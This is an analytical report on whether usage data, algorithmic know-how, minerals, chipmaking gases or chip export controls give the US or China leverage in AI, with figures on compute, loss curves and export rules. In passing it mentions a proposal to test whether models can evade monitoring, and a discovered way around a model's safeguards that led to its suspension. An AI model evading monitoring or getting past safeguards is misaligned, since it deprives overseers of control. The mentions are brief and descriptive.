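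Meta had a similar problem, since social media posts don't show how people do office work. In April 2026 it began recording its American employees' clicks, keystrokes and some of their screens to train its models (Roytburg, 2026). According to an internal memo, the aim was to improve the models where they still performed poorly (Carrier Management, 2026). Meta's decision suggests that records of real work are scarce even for a company with billions of users. But any large employer could get around the shortage in the same way.

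Much of the material in these records belongs to customers, who can object to its use, and a company that alarms its business customers may lose access to their records. In July 2026 researchers found that Grok's programming tool was uploading users' entire code collections, and after an outcry Musk promised to delete them, according to Huxiu. Cursor staff later investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training (The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*).

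No company comes close to having all the users. The concentration index given earlier is equivalent to nearly nine firms sharing model use equally, so the records are probably spread among at least that many. A competitor can also recover some of what a model learned from private records by training on the model's outputs (distillation).

Chips also affect this advantage, because a developer needs them to serve the users whose records it wants. An embargo that limits how many people it can serve also limits what it can learn from them. Releasing open weights avoids the cost of serving users but gives up most of the records. When an American company runs a Chinese model on its own servers, for example, the Chinese developer doesn't see how the model is used.

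## The view that algorithmic know-how is the chokepoint

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed this on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and attributed it to rapid progress in methods.

A run of that size doesn't need an exceptional data center. By the formula given earlier, about 29,000 accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H100 could finish it in 100 days. Huawei's site at Horinger, which has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, could do it in five weeks if its chips worked together as efficiently. People who see know-how as the chokepoint take this as their best evidence. They argue that if a Chinese laboratory has enough hardware to train a frontier Claude model and still can't produce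 one, it must lack the method.

### What Kaplan disclosed

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the company's pretraining losses in November and proposed using them to set common limits on AI development. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the main training run and before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. In return, Kaplan published Anthropic's losses and scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, gives the figures.

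| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The losses can be compared only within a company, because each company measures them on its own data and in its own units (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The two Sonnet models predicted text equally well, yet the later one scored more than ten points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan attributes this to reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't capture.

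Better methods of reinforcement learning count as algorithmic progress, but this kind of training also uses compute, and the table can't separate their effects. Kaplan's claim that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains therefore rests partly on data that Anthropic hasn't published, such as the compute used for each model. He was also arguing a case, since Anthropic opposes limits based on loss alone and has been asking since June for a lower compute threshold in law.

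He adds, however, that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. The final run can be small by comparison. Renting 29,000 chips for 100 days would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026 would pay for more than 130 such runs.

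A good method is extremely valuable to steal, because a thief could use it with a small fraction of the chips that went into finding it.

### How to measure a better method

Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same compute. Researchers express it as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs 10²³ operations to match what an old one achieved with 10²⁴, the gain is 10.

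An experimenter can measure this directly by training one model with a change and another without it. Over longer periods, nobody can rerun every old model, so researchers infer progress from what compute leaves unexplained. Cunningham and colleagues give the usual model as

capability = A × T

where T is training compute and A, the quality of the methods, is whatever remains after dividing capability by T. Economists estimate productivity in a similar way, as the growth that labor and capital don't explain. The weakness is that A includes everything except compute. If a laboratory buys better training data, its "algorithmic progress" goes up even though its researchers have learned nothing.

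The estimate also requires a measure of capability that works for both old and new models. Most benchmarks don't, because early models fail every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by fitting the equation

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

to 1,324 results. The function σ keeps the score between 0 and 100 percent, and α determines how steeply it rises on a given benchmark. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

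Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. This rate is faster than earlier research suggested. A 2024 study, also led by Ho, found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year. Combined with a sixfold gain from methods, this increases what a training run can achieve 24-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, methods contribute 56 percent of that growth, which is a majority but not a dominant share. Kaplan may still be right about 2026, because the estimate by Ho and colleagues covers earlier models.

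The same rates suggest how much secrecy might help the leader. Suppose a laboratory has a twentieth of the leader's compute and increases it fourfold a year. Without new methods, it would take about 26 months to match the leader's current model, as in the earlier example of DeepSeek. If it got every improvement as soon as the leader did, it would take 11 months and stay that far behind as long as both kept growing at those rates. If the leader kept every improvement to itself and the follower found none, the gap would keep widening.

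Followers may catch up even faster than this. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the compute needed to match an existing capability could be falling sixtyfold a year. Commenters doubt such high figures, and benchmark scores can overstate how far a model trained with less compute has caught up.

### Gains that grow with scale

A more serious challenge to the know-how view is that a good method may be worth little to a developer without much compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They removed improvements, such as newer ways of representing word order, one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of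 two. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, well below the 21.7-fold gain that comes from multiplying the separate gains. Even with improvements that other researchers had measured, the total gain for small models stayed below 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes and found that one change, replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, mattered more as the models improved. The LSTM is an older architecture that processes text one piece at a time. It needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The researchers extrapolated that the difference was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute developers were using in 2017.

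The second change that mattered more for larger models was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. A 2020 study led by Kaplan had favored larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla showed that model size and the amount of training text should grow together. Following the 2020 advice wastes little compute on small models, but the waste grows with model size.

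Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the progress they can reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped others.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A is 100, a developer with 100 units of compute reaches a capability of 10,000, while one with 10 units reaches only 100. A tenfold gap in compute thus produces a hundredfold gap in capability. The smaller developer gains nothing by stealing a method that raises A to 1,000, because it lacks the compute to use it.

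Real methods are unlikely to be that useless at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so their figures for large models are extrapolations. Their reconstruction also ends before developers made reinforcement learning central to their models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason for the pattern: laboratories looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. A laboratory under an embargo would look for different methods.

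Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect matters less over short periods. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which is too short a time for growth in compute to inflate the result much. If so, a company could have a real advantage in methods over a competitor of similar size.

For competition between states, the important question is how much compute a method needs before it outperforms the alternatives. The Transformer's advantage was already large at 2017 levels of compute, which any serious laboratory can now afford. Scale is therefore a greater barrier for a university than for DeepSeek or Alibaba. But some of the newest methods may work well only in training runs that Chinese developers can't yet afford, and outsiders can't check because the companies that have tested these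 methods keep the results private.

### How methods leak

Anthropic thinks its methods are worth hiding. In autumn 2026 it let METR, an independent evaluation group, study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

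Leading AI laboratories used to give away their most valuable methods by publishing them. Google researchers published the Transformer, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla results. The leading American laboratories now publish much less about how they train their models, but competitors can still learn from a product that an approach works. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and did not disclose most of the method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper explaining how to train a model of the same kind.

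Staff also take methods with them when they change employers, and trade-secret law does little to prevent it. A researcher who remembers which of fifty approaches worked can save a new employer from testing the other forty-nine.

A spy who copies a model's weights can run the model but doesn't learn how to train its successor. Training code and records of failed experiments would reveal more about how to do that, and they are easier to smuggle out because they are smaller than the weights.

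Developers of open-weight models give away part of their know-how. Anyone can inspect the architecture and continue the training, as Cursor did with Kimi, though the original data and training procedure can stay secret. Goujon and colleagues describe cheap open-weight models close to the frontier as China's response to its shortage of chips. Such releases also lower the price of any secret method that produces a model of the same quality.

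*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on how developers with small budgets catch up, assumes that everyone benefits from better methods. It acknowledges that secret methods could slow these developers considerably, but argues that they continue to catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. A delay may be enough for a company whose lead is worth billions of dollars a month, but it is not enough for a state that wants to keep a rival from having advanced AI at all.

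Know-how therefore gives a laboratory more control over its own models than over its competitors. A laboratory with a better method can build a better model and decide who uses it, but it can't stop a competitor from discovering the same method. A chip factory without an EUV machine, by contrast, can't get one through research alone.

### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

A developer that distills a stronger model by training on its answers learns little about the original's architecture or training, but it can skip much of the trial and error. In Mechanize's example from the previous section, 64 attempts at a task cost $480. If only one of them succeeds, the developer could instead buy a correct solution from a stronger model for $7.50 at the same token price.

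On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

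Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

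Both sides have an interest in their answer. If distillation is the main reason, American companies can regard their lead as stolen and Washington has a strong case for a crackdown. Chinese developers prefer to credit their own researchers. Public evidence doesn't settle how much each contributed, but distillation can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek has published changes to the Transformer that make its models cheaper to train and run, and it could not have learned how to make those changes from another model's answers. Goujon and colleagues list distillation, smuggled chips and rented foreign computing as only partial solutions to China's shortage of compute.

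Developers also can't distill a model without access to it. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, its best released model, a larger gap than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Withholding models from the public for longer would slow distillation but would also reduce the company's revenue.

Blocking suspicious accounts has fewer drawbacks, though a determined buyer can spread its requests over many accounts and intermediaries. Cutting off whole countries is more effective but more damaging. Goujon and colleagues report that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for every user within days of its launch, under export controls, after a way around its safeguards was discovered. The episode showed that a state can deny people an American model overnight, but it also gave foreign customers a reason to choose open-weight models, which nobody can switch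 off.

### Rules that count operations

The disclosure about training compute also matters to lawmakers, who have used compute to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, as 机器之心 notes.

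Anthropic's figure also includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) cites in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong. Most of this year's Claude models therefore appear to fall below California's threshold, but that doesn't necessarily exempt Anthropic. The National Law Review explains that a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold, and that the strictest duties apply if it also has annual revenue of more than $500 million. Some of the remaining Claude models may be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Fable and probably Opus 5.5 exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

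But the law requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, so a very capable model below the threshold could go without one. The law would not cover a company that never exceeded the threshold. Kaplan thinks a developer may in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ operations.

Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned in early 2025 that laws built on the scale of pretraining would weaken as companies found other ways to improve their models. Algorithmic progress weakens them even if companies change nothing else. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If methods have improved sixfold a year since then, a capability that required 10²⁶ operations then now requires about 1.2 × 10²⁵. Anthropic wants to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, which on this estimate would roughly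 restore the law's original reach but would soon be out of date again. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

Export rules face the same difficulty. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. By Anthropic's figures, the rule would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

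Kaplan would rather judge a model by what it can do. He proposes tracking capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to a company's research, with outside evaluators working inside the laboratories. This would suit companies that cooperate, but it wouldn't help a government find a secret project, which was one of the main attractions of counting compute.

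For that reason, backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish new methods on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than its authors thought, a hidden project could be smaller. Another commenter concludes that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long as planned.

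Nesov is less worried. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods discovered since have cut the requirement to a third. A hidden project would still need 10²⁶ operations to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. The project would have to hide a lot of hardware, although the amount needed will keep falling.

Governments can still learn a lot by counting all of a developer's chips. A company with 29,000 accelerators might reproduce a frontier model if it already had the method, but finding the next method takes many experiments and far more chips. A rule based on a developer's total compute would be harder to escape through better algorithms than one based on its largest training run, because a company that needs fewer chips per run can use the rest for more research.

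## The view that minerals and electrical equipment give China the stronger hand

American data centers depend on materials that come mostly from Chinese refineries. People who think China has the stronger hand expect it to answer a chip embargo by withholding what others need to build chips, chipmaking machines and power systems. Goujon and colleagues report that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials, and they believe the country could "short circuit" the AI plans of the United States and its partners.

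This argument extends the hardware view to the materials used in chipmaking. ASML and TSMC can each stop a rival from making advanced chips, but both rely on materials that trace back to China. If China could cut off their supply, it would have power over both companies and, through them, over everyone who depends on their products. To have that power, China would need more than a large market share. The material must have no substitute in AI hardware, and China must be able to stop it from reaching buyers through other countries.

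### Concentration at the refinery

China's share of a mineral usually rises between the ground and the refinery, as figures from Akimitsu show.

| Material | China's share of reserves | Share of mining | Share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | 52% | 69% | 90% |
| Graphite | 32% | 78% | 93% |
| Cobalt | 1% | under 3% | 79% |

Refiners recover gallium and germanium as by-products of other metals. China makes about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, according to *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary (Schnebele, 2026). Goujon and colleagues put its share of germanium at about 79 percent.

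Most gallium comes from bauxite, the ore of aluminum, which contains about 50 parts per million of it. Any refinery that processes bauxite could add equipment to recover the gallium. Western refineries handle about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product, but recover almost no gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium between 2013 and 2016 as cheaper Chinese gallium took over the market. Chinese plants can now make 1.6 million kilograms a year, nearly twice what the whole world produces, so they could easily undercut a newcomer.

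Rare earths are harder to refine. The 17 metals are so chemically similar that a refinery must pass them through hundreds of tanks of solvent to separate them. Costs fall with experience, and Chinese companies have had two decades of heavy investment to gain it. China banned exports of the processing technology in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. A new refinery elsewhere also needs ore and committed customers before anyone will finance it, but factories in China account for more than half of the world's demand for magnet rare earths. Other countries can overcome these obstacles because they have ore, but it would take them years.

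### Four routes into AI hardware

The equipment that makes AI chips and cools servers uses rare earths in its magnets. Lithography machines use motors with permanent magnets to move a wafer at high speed and stop it within a few nanometers of its target. The strongest permanent magnets are an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron, usually with a little dysprosium or terbium so that they keep their strength when hot. Similar magnets drive the robots that carry wafers around a factory and the fans that cool servers. The usual alternative, ferrite, has about a tenth of the magnetic strength.

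Akimitsu cites a US Department of Energy estimate that if the price doubled, manufacturers would cut the heavy rare earths in certain magnets by about 43 percent. For an input that costs so little, this gives a rough elasticity of substitution:

σ ≈ −ln(1 − 0.43) / ln 2 ≈ 0.8

In the earlier model of a cutoff, production stops if an input is missing and σ is 1 or below. The estimate applies to a price rise and may not hold for a complete cutoff, but it suggests that toolmakers can't do without these metals. A cutoff would still affect AI slowly, because chips contain no magnets and existing machines would keep printing chips. Toolmakers also need far fewer magnets than carmakers do, and could outbid them for the remaining supply.

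Yttrium, another rare earth, could affect working factories sooner. Yttrium oxide coats parts inside etching machines to protect them from the plasma that cuts the chip, but the coated parts still wear out.

China's share is highest for gallium, which is also the mineral least connected to AI. AI accelerators and their memory are made of silicon, although Akimitsu lists gallium among the inputs to chips. Manufacturers use two gallium compounds for jobs that silicon does less well. Gallium arsenide goes into radio chips and lasers, including some that carry data between servers. Gallium nitride switches large currents with little loss, so it suits server power supplies. Without gallium nitride, a manufacturer could use silicon or silicon carbide and accept a bulkier or less efficient power supply. Schnebele finds no effective substitute for gallium in many defense applications, so an embargo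 would threaten radar more than AI.

Germanium matters more to a data center. A small amount in the glass core of an optical fiber keeps light from escaping through the sides. Fiber is the largest use of germanium in the United States, according to USGS's *Germanium* (2026). Goujon and colleagues say a rack of AI processors can need dozens of times as much fiber as an ordinary server rack. A shortage would therefore slow new data centers without stopping those already running. Manufacturers could make fiber with a pure silica core and a different outer layer, which costs more, and engineers can use copper for the shortest connections. The United States, Canada and Belgium also have small germanium industries that large orders from cloud companies could help expand.

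The fourth route is electrical equipment. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that China makes more than three-quarters of the world's batteries. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, ship more than half of all solar inverters. Data centers use batteries to keep running in an outage until their generators start, and increasingly to draw less power from the grid when it is busy. Inverters turn the direct current from batteries and solar panels into the alternating current that the grid carries. Every large data center also needs transformers.

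Transformers are essential, but China doesn't control the supply. American buyers get most of their large transformers from factories outside China, including those in the United States, South Korea and Mexico, though some of the parts are Chinese. Goujon and colleagues expect Japan and South Korea to expand their production of grid equipment. Korean and Japanese companies also make batteries, though they usually charge more. A site that runs on gas turbines doesn't need solar inverters. If China refused to sell this equipment, American developers would mainly face delays and higher costs. The delays could still hurt, because a shortage of power already holds up many of their projects.

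Inverters also raise a security problem, since manufacturers can update many of them over the internet. Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. Switching off a rival's inverters remotely would be sabotage, however, and China could probably do it only once before its customers replaced them.

### Gases for chip factories

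A chip factory's supply of gases may be more vulnerable than any of these. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), by the historian Chris Miller and Carl Jackson, values the specialty gases and chemicals for chipmaking at about $5 billion a year, or about half a percent of the chip industry's $1 trillion in sales. Jackson, who has spent more than 25 years in the gas business, says in an interview for ChinaTalk's *The Chemistry of Chips* that a factory needs about 60 of these substances and can't run if any one of them is missing.

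Chipmaking machines deposit silicon using silane gas and etch it away using fluorine compounds. They use another fluorine compound, nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃), to clean their chambers. The fluorine comes from the mineral fluorspar, and Jackson says China controls 70 percent of it. Chemical plants turn fluorspar into hydrofluoric acid, the starting material for a family of gases. After China set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014, provinces competed to build gas plants. One Chinese producer can now make 55,000 tonnes of NF₃ a year, while all of China needs about 8,000.

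Jackson says that Taiwan is "100% reliant" on Chinese supply chains and that a ban on NF₃ exports would shut its chip factories. Unlike gallium, NF₃ is essential to every advanced accelerator. Factories can't stockpile large amounts of every material, because some chemicals corrode their containers and safety permits limit how much a site can store. For hydrofluoric acid, the limit is about a month's supply.

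Other parts of the interview make a complete shutdown seem less likely. Jackson says that a Taiwanese factory buys its specialty materials from at least four or five countries. When an explosion closed an NF₃ plant in Japan, customers found other suppliers and the effect on chipmaking was small. The war in Ukraine cut off a major source of neon in 2022, but chip production hardly suffered. A Chinese ban would be harder to absorb because so much of the spare NF₃ capacity is in China, but South Korean and Japanese companies make the gas too. Cutting off Taiwan's chipmakers would deprive China's own electronics factories of Taiwanese chips. China is also vulnerable because it still has to import helium, which chip factories use for cooling.

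AEI considers American self-sufficiency unrealistic. It recommends stockpiling minerals, investing in selected plants and having chipmakers approve second suppliers in advance. Chipmakers test a new source before using it in production, so a company that starts testing only after an embargo begins may use up its supply of gas before the tests are finished.

### The controls of 2023 to 2026

China began by restricting exports of gallium and germanium. From August 2023, exporters needed a license and had to say who would use the metal. The price of gallium in China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). Foreign stocks ran down, and the rules made it hard to rebuild them because each shipment had to be committed to a use.

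In December 2024, a day after Washington widened its chip controls, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Much Chinese gallium still reached the United States. Schnebele estimates that American imports of the metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11,000 to 25,000 kilograms, although the ban lasted until November. The average price rose by about 30 percent. If China had really withdrawn 99 percent of the supply, buyers would have had to cut their use to a hundredth of its earlier level, and the price would have had to rise tenfold to make them do so, even with a fairly high elasticity of demand of 2.

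Some of the extra gallium may have arrived after the ban ended. But Canada, Japan and Germany supplied two-thirds of American imports from 2021 to 2024 and produce little or no primary gallium, so much of what they sell probably starts out in China. In July 2025, Reuters described Chinese antimony reaching the United States in a similar way, through Thailand and Mexico.

The rare-earth controls worked much better. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licenses for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, and for magnets containing some of them. China sent the United States 333 tons of yttrium in the eight months before the controls and 17 tons in the eight months after, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets.

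China could also treat some customers better than others. It eased some of the restrictions in July, as Keen and Georges (2026) note in a report for S&P Global, but shipments recovered unevenly. In November 2025, magnet shipments to Europe were 60 percent higher than a year earlier, while those to the United States were 11 percent lower. Indirect routes evidently didn't make up the shortfall for American buyers.

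China went much further in October 2025. It added five more rare earths to its list, along with battery and graphite technology, and claimed authority over goods made abroad. Goujon and colleagues explain that a company anywhere would need a Chinese license to ship a magnet, or a product containing one, to another country if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up as little as 0.1 percent of its bill of materials. China also addressed AI hardware directly, promising case-by-case review of rare earths for chips at 14 nanometers or below and for the machines that make them.

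This was China's version of the foreign direct product rule, but it would be difficult to enforce. Chinese officials can't inspect every motor that crosses a border between two other countries. An EUV machine that sells for $250 million would probably fall below the 0.1 percent threshold, because the dysprosium and terbium inside it are probably worth less than $250,000. The rule would more easily apply to ASML's suppliers of magnets and motors. Goujon and colleagues think the threat of enforcement against selected companies might be enough, since China could refuse to sell to any company it caught.

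China never put the October rules fully into effect. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, China suspended them for a year, along with the ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States. It extended both suspensions in November 2026, but only for two months each. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the first extension, on November 9, came as the two governments negotiated a lasting trade deal. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) announced the second on November 24.

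| Chinese control | Introduced | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Licenses for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Five more rare earths, battery technology and the 0.1 percent rule | October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

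The ban on sales to military users remains, though it is easy to miss in reports of a truce. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper Global Times, confirms this. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April 2025 licenses also cover the elements that matter most for high-performance magnets. China can therefore slow shipments of dysprosium or terbium at any time without announcing a new rule.

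### What China got in return

The clearest exchange took place in late 2025. On September 29, the US Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, which would have cut off thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. China announced its October controls ten days later, and after the summit each government suspended its own measure for a year. The White House listed both suspensions in its summary of the deal. The agreement also covered tariffs, port fees and soybeans, so we can't tell exactly what China gained from its rare earth controls, but it is hard to believe that Washington would have suspended its rule so soon after issuing it without them.

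China gained less from an exchange earlier that year, when it used its minerals to regain access to chip design software it had lost only weeks before. In May 2025, Washington restricted sales of the software to China, partly because China was slow to license rare-earth exports. China agreed in June to speed up the licenses, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in early July.

The evidence is mixed on whether minerals won China access to Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier American rules. Washington blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the reversal was part of the deal over magnets. But Nvidia had lobbied hard for it, arguing that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so the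 chip may not have been what they most wanted. There is even less evidence that minerals explain Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of the faster H200, which Nvidia had also sought.

China's gallium controls had no visible success. The United States tightened its chip rules in October 2023, two months after China began requiring export licenses, and again in December 2024. Rare earths gave China more influence because a shortage of magnets soon stopped car factories and threatened weapons production. China's most effective leverage over AI policy thus came from materials whose main uses have little to do with AI. As Clayton and colleagues' theory of joint threats predicts, a government can use leverage in one industry to win concessions in another, so a mineral with little role in AI hardware can still help a country get chips.

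Even the rare-earth threat has limits. China has not obtained EUV machines or Nvidia's Blackwell chips with it. Days before Trump and Xi met again in November 2026, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centers, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). On November 23, Washington blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia, including one under investigation for supplying Chinese customers. China extended its suspension of the gallium ban the next day. The rare-earth threat did not deter these restrictions, though China may have been saving it for something more important, such as the chip measures in the American defense bill.

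Rhodium Group still expects fear of retaliation to keep Washington from enforcing its controls as strictly as it could. It estimates that strict enforcement would give the United States 12 times China's computing power in 2027, instead of 6 times. If China's leverage over minerals were enough to prevent that, it would help Chinese AI more than any shipment of chips has so far. But there are other reasons for weak enforcement, since Rhodium Group also cites the changing influence of technology executives in the White House, and American companies want the Chinese revenue.

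### Small quantities, stockpiles and the cost to China

Skeptics doubt that such small markets could be decisive. The United States imported 25 tons of gallium metal in 2025, worth about $15 million, and all of it would fit in one shipping container. Defenders of the minerals view can reply that losing even a very cheap input stops production if nothing can replace it, but a small quantity is also easy to smuggle and cheap to store. NF₃ supports their case better, because factories use it continuously and need a steady supply of very pure gas.

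American companies held about 3,400 kilograms of gallium at the end of 2025, enough for roughly two months. A five-year supply would cost only $55 million at that year's average import price, but it would be hard to buy, because it is more than a tenth of the world's annual output and China's licensing rules discourage sales for storage. A government that wants a stockpile has to build it while relations with China are good, or pay someone elsewhere to produce the metal.

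The American government's plans for fiscal 2025 allowed it to buy up to 450 tons of magnet blocks and 300 tons of neodymium-praseodymium oxide, according to USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026). Carmakers would use up 450 tons of magnet blocks quickly, but makers of chipmaking tools need much less and could probably last a good while, provided the blocks were the right grade for their motors. A stockpile reserved for chipmaking could protect the AI supply chain at a modest cost, though it would do little to ease the car industry's pressure on Washington.

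A ban also costs Chinese exporters money, though not much. China's entire gallium output is worth about $380 million a year at the October 2024 price, while Nvidia expected the H20 restrictions to reduce its sales by about $8 billion in a single quarter of 2025. China can therefore stop selling gallium for years with little effect on its revenue, whereas every American chip restriction gives a powerful company a reason to want it lifted.

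China loses more when customers look for other suppliers. Since the 2023 controls, companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and the Pentagon has put $29.9 million into a demonstration plant in Louisiana. If producers outside China made a tenth of the world's gallium, they could supply almost five times what the United States consumes. At the elasticity of 2 used above, China could then raise the price only about threefold by withdrawing its gallium, instead of tenfold. Rare earths give China safer leverage because separating them is much harder to learn, and buyers will need Chinese refineries for most of them while the first large competing refineries are still being built.

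## Whether a chip embargo works: the record since 2022

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. No other attempt to use an AI input as a chokepoint has lasted as long or aimed at so large a rival. Supporters of the embargo point out that China has only a small fraction of America's computing power. Critics answer that China's best models have never been much more than a year behind America's.

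### Four years of changing rules

The 2022 rule covered chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and the equipment to make them. It defined banned chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that connection and sold China the A800 and H800, which did the arithmetic for AI about as fast as the original A100 and H100. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on roughly 2,000 H800s. The United States banned sales of the A800 and H800 to China in October 2023, and Nvidia then offered the H20, which has far less processing power but plenty of fast memory. In December 2024 the United States also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately from processors.

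The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened export controls. It blocked H20 sales from April to July 2025, and in December it said it would approve H200 sales. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's study for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy, as long as the chips stayed outside China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then issued a rule to stop this (BIS, 2026). Since November 19, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center they know will provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s. Linked sites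 count as one. Data centers that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned sites.

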